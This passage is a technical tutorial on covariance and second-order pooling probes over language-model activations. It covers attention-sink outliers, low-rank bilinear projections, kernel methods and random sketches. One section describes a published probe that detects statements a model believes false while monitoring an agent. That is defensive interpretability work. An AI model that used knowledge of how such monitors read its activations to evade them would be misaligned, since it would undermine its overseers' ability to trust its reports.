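
An attention head collects information from earlier tokens using weights that sum to one. Many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, an uninformative token that is usually the first in the sequence. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* describes the sink as roughly a way for a head to do nothing, because the vector a head reads from the first token is close to zero. The same token usually has massive activations, meaning that a few of its coordinates are thousands of times larger than normal.

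The paper found that the length of the first token's activation jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first six layers, in six models of up to 8 billion parameters tested on 7,500 maths problems. Models of 70 to 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern, though they were tested on a single problem. In Llama 3 8B, removing what the first feed-forward block adds to the start token kept its activation within twice the length of the others and eliminated the attention sinks. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance by shrinking the other tokens' activations instead, so the ratio of the first token's length to the others' is a better check than the first token's length alone.

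The imbalance is largest in the middle layers and falls below a factor of ten near the end of the model. Unfortunately, the paper's linear probes also worked best in the middle layers, at 25 to 75% of the model's depth.

Some models have no special start token, but this doesn't avoid the problem. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first ordinary token's activation in Qwen3-4B becomes massive at one layer. After that layer, the activation points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. It therefore gives a probe very little information about the text, yet accounts for most of S.

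Genomic models, which the first covariance probes of 2026 used, show the same pattern. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a surge in token lengths and a drop in effective rank at layer 11 of the model Evo, so it recommends layer 10.

A moderate case shows the effect on S. Suppose one token's activation has length 1,000 and the other 49 have length 100. The squared lengths are 1,000,000 for the first and 490,000 for the rest together, so the first supplies 67% of the trace. The table also assumes that all 50 activations are perpendicular.

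| Treatment | First token's share of the trace | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 2.2 |
| Subtract the text's mean | 66% | 2.2 |
| Drop the first token | 0% | 49 |
| Scale every token to equal length | 2% | 50 |

Centring the activations hardly helps. Only a fiftieth of the outlier's activation enters the mean, so subtracting the mean leaves the outlier's norm nearly unchanged.

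An outlier that is identical in every text adds a constant to S only if all texts have the same length. The outlier enters S with weight 1/T, so the largest entries of S shrink as the number of tokens grows. A probe can then learn text length unintentionally.

### Dropping, scaling or down-weighting the outlier

Dropping the first token is the simplest remedy and loses almost no information, because its activation varies so little between texts. Outliers can remain, since massive activations also occur on delimiters. Comparing the largest activation norm in each text with the median norm will reveal them.

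Per-token normalisation divides each activation by its own length, so every token contributes exactly 1/T of the trace. The model does something similar before attention, where, as Shi and colleagues explain, a normalisation step rescales each activation and keeps only its direction, apart from some learned weights. Per-token normalisation loses any information in the activation lengths of ordinary tokens, and it counts very short activations as much as long ones. Capping lengths at, say, the text's median or 95th percentile is a compromise that preserves more of the ordinary variation.

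These steps have to come before pooling. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* clips each pooled vector at the 95th percentile of its absolute values and then scales it to unit length. In second-order pooling, clipping at that stage would be too late because the outlier would already have contributed to S.

The order of centring and scaling also matters. If the first of a text's 50 token activations is 1,000 times as long as the others, the mean is about 20 times as long as an ordinary activation. After centring, every ordinary activation points almost exactly away from the outlier, so scaling them to equal length makes them nearly identical. Dropping the outlier or scaling the activations before centring avoids this.

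Tyler's estimator, a more elaborate method from robust statistics, repeatedly down-weights samples that lie far out relative to the current covariance estimate. Its basic form needs more samples than coordinates, so it can't be used on 50 tokens at full width. *Shrinkage MMSE estimators of covariances beyond the zero-mean and stationary variance assumptions* (Flasseur, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2024) presents estimators that allow samples to have unequal variances and an unknown mean, and tests them on simulations and a detection problem in astronomy. There seems to be no published comparison of these methods on token activations. I would start by dropping the first token, then try per-token normalisation and keep it if it improves held-out accuracy.

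### A large shared mean

Token activations often share a large mean across all texts. Since S = C + mm', the share of the trace of S that comes from a text's mean m is |m|² divided by the average squared length of the text's token activations. This is easy to compute after removing the outlier.

A large shared mean changes what an uncentred probe measures. Take one direction along which every token equals 10 plus noise z with variance 1. Its square is

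(10 + z)² = 100 + 20z + z²

Averaged over 50 independent tokens, 20z has a standard deviation of 2.8 between texts, compared with 0.2 for z². Most of the variation in the second moment along this direction therefore comes from small shifts in the text's mean. A probe on S could match or beat a probe on the mean here while using mostly first-order information.

Centring each text removes this effect, but also removes any information in the text's mean that the probe could use. When tokens are correlated, it also removes some real variation. At r = 0.8, the mean of 50 tokens is noisy enough that centring lowers the measured variance by about a sixth, compared with 2% for independent tokens. A gentler option is to subtract a single mean, computed from the training texts, from every token. This removes the shared offset and preserves the differences between texts.

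### Activations that drift with position

Later tokens have more context, so their activations differ from those of earlier tokens. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) examined Llama 3.2-1B on 262,144 sentences, at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. The entropy of the hidden states at each position rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, and it did so at later positions in deeper layers. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of activations also rises with position, and that the correlation between tokens depends on where they occur in the text. An artificial signal with constant statistics showed neither effect.

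Generated text can also change in content as it goes along. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle*, Qwen3-14B's 128-token responses to image captions typically began with a generic preamble, then repeated the prompt and recalled relevant facts before describing the scene.

Under drift, C contains the average covariance at each position plus the spread of the position means. If activations move steadily along one direction by two standard deviations from the first token to the last, the drift adds a third to C's variance along that direction. If the text stopped halfway, the drift would add only a twelfth, so C depends on length even when the content is unchanged. S contains the same spread, plus the outer product of the text's overall mean.

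A simple test for drift is to subtract the mean activation in the first half of each text from the mean in the second half, then average the difference over many texts. Correlation between tokens makes this difference noisy in a single text, but the differences should cancel out across texts unless the drift is systematic. Subtracting the average training activation at each position removes a shift shared by every text. It doesn't remove phases that begin at different positions in different texts, or changes in the covariance. Pooling the same range of positions from every text at least makes the covariance matrices comparable.

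### What published spectra show about single texts

The error formula uses the participation ratio of the activations within a text. Most published measurements are instead of the entropy of the scaled eigenvalues. The exponential of this entropy, the entropy-based effective rank, is never smaller than the participation ratio and can be much larger. In the example with one token of length 1,000, the entropy-based effective rank is 6.8 and the participation ratio is 2.2.

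In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) computed this entropy within single prompts. It dipped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token, and more deeply in larger models. BERT, which reads text in both directions, kept a high entropy throughout. Entropy rose with prompt length, but more slowly after normalisation for length, which suggests that each extra token adds less new information. Repeated tokens lowered the entropy in the middle layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) finds a similar high-low-high pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, with peaks at around layers 27 and 28.

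The dip in entropy is weak evidence for a low participation ratio, because it reflects one token and reveals little about the covariance of the rest. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that the entropy in Llama 3 8B fell to 0.02, which corresponds to roughly one direction, but stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 when the first token was kept from becoming massive. The higher value is hard to convert into a number of directions, because the paper describes its entropies both as normalised and as bits. In a 200-token text, 0.5 would mean about 14 directions if the entropy is normalised and 1.4 if it is in bits.

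*How Language Models Compress and Compare* reports that effective rank reached its minimum between the first and last layers in 99.97% of cases with centring and 85.7% without. Scaling the token vectors to equal length after centring gave 91.3%. This doesn't cleanly test whether long vectors cause the dip, because centring first lets a very long vector affect the direction of all the others. The dip was absent at initialisation and appeared during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

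Effective rank rises by an average of 23.2 from its minimum to the final layer. Since it can't be less than 1, its average at the final layer is at least 24.2. This bound applies to the entropy-based count, and the participation ratio could still be smaller. Prompt length, formatting and activation norms together explained 62% of the variation in the size of the rise, so it is risky to apply the figure to other kinds of text.

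Published participation ratios may also fail to show how far token activations depart from independent samples. *In Machina N400* (2025) plots these ratios for each layer of Phi-2, for sentences with and without a semantic violation. The largest early difference between the two was 1.9 dimensions. The values appear to pool many sentences, which would mix variation within sentences with variation between them.

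A probe builder needs the participation ratio within a text, computed after removing the first token and the shared mean, and corrected for the small number of tokens. None of these studies reports it, so a value of 20 is a convenient assumption, and the low entropy of middle layers supports it only weakly.

The correction by Chun and colleagues averages squared inner products over pairs of different samples, and the samples in each pair must be independent. For tokens, one can restrict the average to pairs that are far apart. With r = 0.8 and a true ratio of 20, a gap of at least 15 tokens keeps the inflation of that average below 3%, and a 50-token text has 630 such pairs. Correlations that fade slowly require a wider gap, and a short text may not be long enough to provide one.

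## Projecting activations to fewer dimensions before pooling

The full second moment has too many entries to estimate accurately from the available tokens, and a probe on it has too many weights to fit well with the available labelled texts. Low-rank projection reduces both numbers by mapping each activation from d to k dimensions before pooling, with k often 64. It also restricts which scores the probe can compute, so poorly chosen directions discard signal along with noise.

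### The learned bottleneck

Goodfire's covariance probe has two d by k matrices of learned weights, L and R. Multiplying the T by d activations X by each of them gives two T by k matrices, XL and XR, which the probe pools into

M = (XL)'(XR)/T

M is a k by k matrix whatever the length of the text. Entry (a, b) of M is the average over tokens of (lₐ'xₜ)(r_b'xₜ), where lₐ is column a of L and r_b is column b of R. This entry is large when left feature a and right feature b are active on the same tokens.

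Since S = X'X/T, M equals L'SR, so projecting S after pooling would give the same matrix. Projecting first takes much less computation and avoids storing a d by d matrix. For 50 tokens with d = 4,096 and k = 64, it takes about 26 million multiplications, compared with 839 million to compute S.

L and R are untied, meaning that training can give them different values, so M is generally not symmetric. In the motif example, this allows one column on each side to isolate the product of the two features. With L = (1, 0)' and R = (0, 1)', M is the average product of the motif and loop coordinates, which is 1/3 when both fire on the same token and 0 when they fire on different ones. If L and R had to be equal, a single column l could only give the average of (l'x)², which also grows when one feature fires strongly by itself, so isolating the product would take two columns.

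Subtracting a text's mean m from its activations changes M to M − (L'm)(R'm)'. Goodfire found that this did not help, but give no figures. One possible reason is that an uncentred M can also contain information about the mean. If a left feature has nearly the same value c on every token, its products with a right feature average to about c times the right feature's mean, and centring removes this information.

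### Training the projection with and without labels

In the supervised version, L and R train together with the classifier that reads M. Sarfati and colleagues use a linear readout with a k by k weight matrix W and a constant b:

score = trace(W'M) + b

The gradient of this score is SRW' with respect to L, SLW with respect to R, and M with respect to W. Each gradient depends on the other two matrices, and the problem is not convex, unlike fitting a linear probe to fixed features. L and R can't both start at zero, because all three gradients would then be zero.

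Sarfati and colleagues set k to 64 for their probes on a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the probes with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, and kept the version with the lowest loss on a held-out 10% of the training questions. This form of early stopping matters when a probe has far more weights than labels.

The unsupervised version treats the projections as an autoencoder, a model that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs S as LMR', and training minimises the Frobenius norm of LMR' − S. For a single text, the best reconstruction of rank k keeps the k largest eigenvalues of S. Setting both L and R to the matching eigenvectors achieves this, and the error is zero if the text has no more than k tokens. Reconstruction is harder across many texts because they all share the same L and R.

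Goodfire's sample code computes the d by d matrices explicitly. If we square the norm, we can avoid this by expanding it:

‖LMR' − S‖² = trace(M'(L'L)M(R'R)) − 2‖M‖² + ‖S‖²

The last term doesn't depend on L or R, so we can drop it during training, and the other terms involve only k by k matrices. If L and R are the same matrix P with orthonormal columns, the loss simplifies to ‖S‖² − ‖P'SP‖². Minimising it over many texts means maximising the sum of ‖P'SP‖², whereas principal component analysis (PCA) without centring maximises the sum of trace(P'SP), the total variance it keeps.

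These objectives can select different directions. Suppose that direction u has variance 10 in one text and 0 in another, while direction v has variance 6 in both. With k = 1, PCA selects v, because its total variance is 12 and u's is 10. The squared reconstruction loss selects u, because 10² is more than 6² + 6². Goodfire's code leaves the norm unsquared, which gives extreme texts less influence, and would select v here. All three favour directions with large variance, whether or not those directions are related to the label. Goodfire suggest that one can also mix the reconstruction objective with supervised training.

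### A linear readout of M is a low-rank readout of S

The projection limits the classifier as well as shrinking the data. To see this, substitute M = L'SR into the linear readout and move R to the front, which doesn't change the trace:

trace(W'M) = trace(W'L'SR) = trace(RW'L'S) = trace(A'S), where A = LWR'

The probe is therefore a linear probe on the full second moment, with weights A. The matrix A has rank at most k because it is a product that includes the k by k matrix W, and the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of any factor.

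Conversely, any d by d weight matrix of rank at most k can be obtained from some choice of L, W and R. Its singular value decomposition can be written as PDQ', where P and Q have k columns and D is diagonal, so setting L = P, W = D and R = Q gives that matrix. Linear readouts of M are therefore the same set of probes as linear readouts of S whose weight matrix has rank at most k.

For a single token, the score x'Ax depends on the activation x only through L'x and R'x. With k = 64, these are 128 numbers computed from the 4,096 entries of x. If the activations of two texts differ only in directions perpendicular to all the columns of L and R, the probe gives both texts the same score for any W.

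Because S is symmetric, only the symmetric part of A affects the score, and this can have rank up to 2k. Each product of two features is a difference of two squares:

(u'x)(v'x) = ¼[((u + v)'x)² − ((u − v)'x)²]

An untied bottleneck of width 64 can therefore represent any symmetric weight matrix with at most 64 positive and at most 64 negative eigenvalues. A tied one can represent only matrices with at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues in total, whatever their signs. Both would be too narrow if a label depended on the overall variance along 100 directions, with positive weight on each.

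The proof also shows that a diagonal W is enough. Off-diagonal entries may affect training, but they don't add any new scores. With a diagonal W, the score is a weighted sum of k products, (lₐ'x)(rₐ'x), averaged over tokens. *Hadamard Product for Low-rank Bilinear Pooling* (Kim, On and colleagues, 2016) uses the same form to combine a vector for a question with a vector for an image. It factors the weight matrix as UV' and writes x'UV'y as the sum of the entries of the elementwise product of U'x and V'y. Using one token's activation for both x and y gives the bottleneck with a diagonal readout.

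Kim and colleagues also point out that adding constants to the projections produces linear terms. For a probe, the average of (l'x + b)(r'x + c) is

l'Sr + c(l'm) + b(r'm) + bc

so a bottleneck with biases can use the text's mean directly, without relying on a feature that happens to be constant.

### How much rank a classifier needs

The best evidence that low rank is enough comes from image classification. In *Low-rank Bilinear Pooling for Fine-Grained Classification*, Kong and Fowlkes (2016) trained one linear classifier for each of 200 bird species on second-order features from an image network with 512 channels. Most eigenvalues of the 512 by 512 weight matrices were close to zero. Keeping only ten eigenvectors per classifier, without retraining, gave nearly the same accuracy as the full matrices.

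They then built the limit into training by writing the weights as U₊U₊' − U₋U₋'. The score is the total squared activity along the columns of U₊ minus the total along the columns of U₋, so they never have to compute the pooled matrix. In the final version, all 200 classifiers share one projection from 512 to 100 dimensions, and each has rank 8. This version reached 84.2% accuracy on the bird images with 0.8 MB of parameters, compared with 84.0% and 200 MB for full second-order features.

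Kong and Fowlkes also give a theoretical argument for low rank, which holds if each training matrix has rank one but not in general. The weights are a weighted sum of the N training matrices, so they conclude that the rank is below N when N is small. But the second moment of a text of T tokens can have rank up to T, so N texts can produce weights of rank up to NT. With 50 tokens each, 82 texts are enough to reach the full rank of 4,096.

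Low rank is therefore an extra assumption about the label, and it can be false even when labelled texts are scarce. The results on birds make the assumption plausible, but Kong and Fowlkes fine-tuned the image network along with the final classifier, so training could have moved the relevant information into a few directions. A probe uses the activations of a frozen model, which can't adapt in this way.

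### Learned, principal-component and random projections

A probe can also use a projection that doesn't depend on the labels, usually by multiplying the covariance S by the same matrix P on both sides. The result, P'SP, is symmetric, and only the readout has to be learned from the labels.

| Projection | Data it needs | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Labelled texts | Directions that do not help on the training labels |
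| Principal components | Texts without labels | Directions with little variance |
| Random | None | Most of the detail, without regard to variance or labels |

The principal components of tokens pooled from many texts are much easier to estimate than those of a single text's tokens. In the spiked model at width 4,096, the variance a component needs to be detectable falls from about ten times the background variance with 50 independent tokens to about 1.3 times with 50,000.

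A high-variance direction isn't necessarily useful, though. Suppose 64 directions have variance 10 in every text, and another has variance 1 in one class and 2 in the other. The first 64 principal components contain no information about the class. A probe could separate the classes well using the remaining direction, because the variance estimated from 50 independent tokens would be higher for a text from the second class than for one from the first about 99% of the time.

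In real activations, the leading components may also describe the attention sink or the mean that all texts share. Dropping the first token and subtracting the training mean before PCA keeps both out of the k components. Scaling each coordinate to unit variance also changes the components, because PCA then finds directions of high correlation instead of high variance.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) projects to 64 principal components before probing, based on the common view that a few components contain most of the variation relevant to a task. It cites Skean and colleagues for this, but the low entropies they report measure how variance is spread and are weak evidence of where labels lie. *H-Probes* (2026) tested different numbers of components in probes for tree structure in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and accuracy increased as the number rose to 50. The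 paper still uses ten, because removing a larger subspace from the activations had less targeted effects on the model. These probes use single token activations or their means, so they are only indirect evidence about second-order pooling.

A random projection from d to k dimensions, with entries drawn from a normal distribution, retains on average k/d of the squared length of any given direction. For k = 64 and d = 4,096, this is 1/64. If the variance of isotropic activations doubles along one direction, the variance after projection rises by only about 1.6%, even along the closest direction in the random subspace. The standard error of a variance estimated from 50 independent tokens is 20%, so the increase is practically undetectable.

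Random projection works much better if the activations occupy few dimensions. If they lie exactly in a 20-dimensional subspace, a random projection to 64 dimensions is almost surely one-to-one on that subspace. A linear readout of P'SP can then compute every score that a linear readout of S could. Real activations will fall somewhere between these two cases.

With enough labeled texts, a learned projection can find a low-variance direction that predicts the label, but with few it can just as easily find directions that separate the training texts by chance. Kong and Fowlkes combined two of these approaches by initializing the shared projection with the principal components of the training images and then fine-tuning it. A probe builder could do the same with token activations.

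### Fitting principal components on training texts only

Fitting PCA on the test texts leaks information even though PCA doesn't use labels. The components will include directions along which those texts vary, so the projection preserves the test texts better than it would new ones. The difference is probably small with thousands of similar texts, but with a few dozen, one unusual test text could determine a whole component.

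*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) is a good example of how to avoid this. Its probes predict whether a model's answer is correct, using standardised features, PCA and a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The paper chooses the number of components and the penalty strength by five-fold cross-validation on only the training and validation questions, keeping all answers to the same question in one fold.

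When k is chosen by cross-validation, each fold needs its own PCA. The means, scales and components should be computed from that fold's training texts and then applied to its held-out texts. After choosing k, one can refit everything on all the training texts and apply it once to the test set. For data like that of Sarfati and colleagues, all completions of the same question should go in the same fold, because a random split would put some in the training texts and others in the held-out texts.

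*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* applies a single PCA transformation to all the examples in each setting. This is fine as long as the PCA was not fitted on the test examples. Fitting it on a separate collection of unlabelled texts would also be safe, and could use far more tokens than the labelled set contains.

### Parameter counts

The counts below are for one layer at d = 4,096 and k = 64, including a constant:

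| Probe | Parameters fitted to the labels |
|---|---|
| Linear readout of P'SP, with P fixed | 2,081 |
| Linear probe on the mean | 4,097 |
| Learned bottleneck with linear readout | 528,385 |
| Linear probe on the full symmetric second moment | 8,390,657 |

In the bottleneck probe, L and R have 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 weights, the readout has 64² = 4,096, and the constant adds one. The probe has about one-sixteenth as many parameters as the full probe but 129 times as many as a probe on the mean. With a fixed projection, the readout needs only the 2,080 distinct entries of a symmetric 64 by 64 matrix. A second-order probe can therefore have fewer trained parameters than a mean probe, but its directions are then chosen without using the labels.

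At width 4,096, a bottleneck would have about 45 parameters for each of the 11,835 outputs that Sarfati and colleagues used per GLM model. *A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model for Computational Prioritization and Functional Annotation* uses a smaller input width of 768, so its two projections to 64 dimensions contain 98,304 weights. Its training set had 4,818 labelled variants, or about 20 weights per variant, before the paper discarded some of the negative examples.

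### Choosing k

For a fixed projection, the number of labelled texts, n, gives a natural upper limit on k. With n = 500 and k = 31, the covariance matrix has 496 distinct entries, so the probe can't fit arbitrary numerical labels exactly. With k = 32 it has 528, and the probe usually can, so from there on only held-out accuracy is informative.

A learned projection has no such limit. Even at k = 1 and d = 4,096, it has 8,194 parameters, far more than 500. Reducing k helps, but early stopping and weight decay probably matter more when labels are scarce.

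Short sequences are a reason to choose a smaller k. Projection reduces the error in the estimated matrix because a k by k covariance has a participation ratio of at most k. For independent Gaussian tokens and a fixed P, the relative squared error of P'SP is then at most (k + 1)/T. With 50 tokens and k = 64, this bound is 1.3, compared with an error of 82 for the full matrix in the isotropic case. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require k = 4.

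A linear readout doesn't need the whole matrix to be accurate, so k = 64 is still reasonable for texts of 50 tokens if there are enough labels to determine the weights.

Methods that use the eigenvalues of the matrix are more sensitive to T. A centred k by k covariance is singular whenever T is at most k. With 30 tokens and k = 64, at least 35 eigenvalues are zero, or 34 without centring, and shorter texts have more. The inverse and logarithm of a singular matrix are undefined without a correction.

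We can try several widths, such as 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and compare them on held-out groups of training texts. Published covariance probes give little guidance on which width to choose. Sarfati et al. and the melon study both use 64, despite having very different data.

One can also train at a large width and then check how much of it the probe uses. Following Kong and Fowlkes, one can compute the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of LWR', remove the smallest ones, and see whether held-out accuracy falls. The accuracy check is important because a small weight on a high-variance direction can still have a large effect. Looking at the columns of L directly is less useful because replacing L by LB and W by B⁻¹W, for any invertible k by k matrix B, leaves every score unchanged.

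### The early-fusion covariance probe

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate design to detect statements that a language model believes to be false. It adapts an early-fusion covariance probe from a Goodfire library that is not public. Unlike Goodfire's published bottleneck, the probe uses several layers, one projection instead of two, a centred covariance, and a separate branch for the mean.

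The probe takes activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. It scales each activation to the same root-mean-square size so that a massive activation cannot dominate because of its large norm. For each token, it then joins the six activations into one vector of 6d numbers (24,576 at d = 4,096). Joining the layers before any learned projection is called "early fusion". It allows the covariance to include products of features from different layers, which separate covariances for each layer would leave out.

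From there the probe has two branches. The mean branch projects each joined vector to 64 dimensions, adds a learned constant, and averages over tokens. The covariance branch uses a separate projection to 64 dimensions, subtracts the text's mean from the projected vectors, and computes their 64 by 64 covariance matrix. It then applies a fixed amount of shrinkage to this matrix and takes the matrix square root.

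The probe computes 256 bilinear features from the resulting matrix Q, each of the form a'Qb, where a and b are learned vectors of length 64. A linear classifier takes these features and the 64 numbers from the mean branch as its 320 inputs.

The 256 features may sound like a large increase in flexibility, but they don't let the probe compute anything that a plain linear readout of Q couldn't. If feature j has vectors aⱼ and bⱼ and the classifier gives it weight wⱼ, then

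Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ'Qbⱼ = trace(B'Q), where B = Σⱼ wⱼaⱼbⱼ'

B is a 64 by 64 weight matrix, but because Q is symmetric, only 2,080 distinct numbers in B matter. The probe uses 33,024 parameters to represent them. The extra parameters may change how easily the probe trains, but they don't change the set of scores it can produce.

The square root has a bigger effect. Without it, the covariance branch would be a linear readout of the centred 6d by 6d covariance with weights of rank at most 64. The square root makes the score nonlinear in the covariance, so the low-rank equivalence applies to Q but not to the covariance of the original activations.

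Hollinsworth and colleagues give the total parameter count as 768d + 33,153, or 3,178,881 at d = 4,096. About 99% of these parameters are in the two projections. They chose the training settings using 152,980 labelled transcripts, so there were about 21 parameters per transcript, compared with 45 in the GLM example. They searched over the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, and weight decay, but kept the projection width at 64. The best setting used no weight decay.

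The covariance often comes from very few tokens, even when the transcript is long, because the probe reads only the final user and assistant turns. When Hollinsworth and colleagues monitor an agent, these turns contain a one-sentence question about its behaviour and a one-word answer that they supply. About 76% of the training transcripts also end with a follow-up question. If such an exchange has 20 tokens, at least 45 of the covariance's 64 directions have zero variance before shrinkage.

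## Avoiding the d-squared features with Gram matrices and random sketches

Projection shrinks the covariance by discarding most directions before pooling. Two other approaches use every direction without storing d² numbers per text. Kernel methods compute exact inner products between second moments directly from the activations, and random sketches replace each second moment with a shorter vector that approximately preserves those inner products.

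At width 4,096, the second moment S has 16,777,216 entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these take 67 MB per text and 671 GB for 10,000 texts. Storing only the distinct entries halves this to 336 GB. The activations of 10,000 texts with 50 tokens each take only 8.2 GB.

### Exact inner products without the matrix

A ridge probe on S chooses weights A that minimise the squared prediction errors on the training texts plus a penalty λ‖A‖². As in the exact fit described earlier, the best A is a weighted sum of the training matrices, Σᵢ αᵢSᵢ, because any part of A perpendicular to them would increase the penalty without changing a prediction. With the penalty, the coefficients solve

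(K + λI)α = y

where y holds the labels and K, the kernel matrix, holds the inner products trace(SₐS_b) as before. The score of a new text is Σᵢ αᵢ trace(SᵢS_new), so training and prediction both need only inner products. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, can use the same K.

To compute an entry of K, substitute the definition of S and reorder the product inside the trace:

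trace(SₐS_b) = trace(Xₐ'XₐX_b'X_b)/(TₐT_b) = ‖XₐX_b'‖²/(TₐT_b)

XₐX_b' is the Tₐ by T_b table of inner products between the tokens of the two texts, so this is the pairwise identity of Gao and colleagues in matrix form. When the two texts are the same, the table is the Gram matrix XX'.

The two motif texts from the first section make a small example. Text a has activations (1, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0), and text b has (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0). XₐX_b' has two entries equal to 1 and the rest zero, so the inner product is 2/9. The same calculation for each text with itself gives

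K = (1/9) × [4, 2; 2, 2]

With label 1 for text a, label 0 for text b and no penalty, the solution is α = (4.5, −4.5). This gives the weights A = 4.5(Sₐ − S_b) = [0, 1.5; 1.5, 0], so the score depends only on the product of the two coordinates.

For centred covariances, subtract each text's mean from its activations before computing the table. To include the mean as a feature, append √c to every activation. Each token pair then contributes (x'y + c)², and the kernel becomes

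trace(SₐS_b) + 2c mₐ'm_b + c²

so c controls how much the means count relative to the second moments.

### When the exact kernel is the best choice

The table for one pair of texts takes T²d multiplications if both have T tokens. With stored second moments, the same inner product would take d² multiplications, or about half that using symmetry. At d = 4,096:

| Tokens per text | Multiplications per pair | Memory for the activations of 10,000 texts |
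|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 million | 1.6 GB |
| 50 | 10.2 million | 8.2 GB |
| 64 | 16.8 million | 10.5 GB |
| 500 | 1,024 million | 82 GB |

The two methods need the same amount of arithmetic when a text has √d = 64 tokens, or about 45 if we store only half of each symmetric matrix. For longer texts, the kernel needs more arithmetic but still uses less memory up to about 2,000 tokens.

For 10,000 texts of 50 tokens, computing K requires about 5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which take less than a minute on hardware that performs 10¹³ per second. Storing K takes 400 MB. Anyone tuning λ by cross-validation can compute K once and select the rows and columns for each fold.

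The number of texts, n, is the main limit. *Improved Random Features for Dot Product Kernels* (Wacker, Kanagawa and Filippone, 2022) states that the computation for exact kernel methods usually grows as n³, or at least n². With 100,000 texts, K would take 40 GB, and a direct solution would take 1,000 times as long as with 10,000.

Prediction can also be slow. *Random Feature Maps for Dot Product Kernels* (Kar and Karnick, 2012) points out that a kernel classifier must compare each new example with every training example that has a nonzero coefficient, and that the number of these examples tends to grow with the training set. Scoring a new 50-token text against 10,000 others of the same length takes about 10¹¹ multiplications. This particular kernel allows us to avoid these comparisons by computing A = Σᵢ αᵢSᵢ once after training and storing it. The matrix takes up 67 MB, and scoring a 50-token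 text with it takes 839 million multiplications.

The exact kernel is therefore the best choice for up to a few tens of thousands of texts with up to several dozen tokens each. It needs no random draws or choice of sketch length, and its optimisation problem is convex. It suits the forecasting probes of Sarfati and colleagues much less well, because their sequences had up to 8,192 tokens, and computing the kernel for one pair of that length would take 275 billion multiplications.

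### Random Maclaurin

A sketch replaces each activation x with a vector φ(x) of D numbers such that φ(x)'φ(y) is close to (x'y)². Averaging φ over a text's tokens gives a pooled sketch, and the inner product of two pooled sketches approximates trace(SₐS_b). A linear probe can then take the D numbers as input, so training compute grows with n instead of n².

Kar and Karnick introduced Random Maclaurin features for any kernel that is a power series in x'y with nonnegative coefficients. Their method draws the degree of each feature at random. Second-order pooling needs only degree two, which leaves a short algorithm:

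1. Draw two D by d matrices, W₁ and W₂, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Use the same two matrices for every token of every text.
2. For each token, compute W₁x and W₂x, multiply them entry by entry, and divide by √D.
3. Average the results over the tokens of the text.

This estimate is unbiased. For one row w of W₁, the expectation of (w'x)(w'y) is the sum over i and j of xᵢyⱼE[wᵢwⱼ], which equals x'y because E[wᵢwⱼ] is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. The matching row of W₂ is independent and gives another factor of x'y, so the expected product is (x'y)². Averaging over the D rows doesn't change this expectation, and averaging over token pairs then gives trace(SₐS_b) as the expected value from the pooled sketches.

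The variance follows from a similar count. In the expectation of (w'x)²(w'y)², only terms whose four indices match in pairs survive, which leaves

q = |x|²|y|² + 2[(x'y)² − Σᵢ xᵢ²yᵢ²]

With two independent rows, the variance of φ(x)'φ(y) is exactly [q² − (x'y)⁴]/D, as Wacker and colleagues show for general degrees. If c is now the squared cosine of the angle between x and y, q is at most (1 + 2c)|x|²|y|², and the variance is at most

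(1 + 4c + 3c²)|x|⁴|y|⁴/D ≤ 8|x|⁴|y|⁴/D

For perpendicular activations the bound is eight times smaller.

The motif texts show how noisy a single feature is. For text a, Sₐ has all entries equal to 1/3, and for text b, S_b is the identity divided by 3. With D = 1, the product of their pooled sketches is 8/9 with probability 1/4 and zero otherwise. Its mean is the true value, 2/9, but its standard deviation is 0.38. With D = 1,000 the standard deviation falls to 0.012, or about 5% of the true value. A sketch of 1,000 numbers is far larger than these matrices, which have only three distinct entries each. Sketches are useful when d is large, because the bound on their error doesn't depend on d.

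### Tensor Sketch

Tensor Sketch reaches a similar accuracy with much less computation. It builds on the count sketch, which assigns each coordinate i a random bucket h(i) from 0 to D − 1 and a random sign s(i), then adds up the signed coordinates in each bucket. The algorithm for degree two is:

1. Draw two independent sets of buckets and signs, (h₁, s₁) and (h₂, s₂), and keep them fixed.
2. For each token, compute the two count sketches C₁x and C₂x.
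3. Take the Fourier transform of both, multiply the results entry by entry, and apply the inverse transform.
4. Average over the tokens of the text.

Step 3 computes the circular convolution of C₁x and C₂x, which adds the product of entry a of C₁x and entry b of C₂x to position a + b, modulo D, for every pair (a, b). Each product xᵢxⱼ is therefore added to position h₁(i) + h₂(j), modulo D, with sign s₁(i)s₂(j). The result is a count sketch of all d² products, computed without listing them.

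Take x = (1, 2) and D = 3, with buckets h₁ = (0, 2) and h₂ = (1, 2) and signs s₁ = (+, −) and s₂ = (+, +). The count sketches are C₁x = (1, 0, −2) and C₂x = (0, 1, 2). Their circular convolution is (−2, −3, 2). Placing the four products directly gives the same answer:

| Product | Value | Bucket | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₁ | 1 | 1 | + |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 2 | + |
| x₂x₁ | 2 | 0 | − |
| x₂x₂ | 4 | 1 | − |

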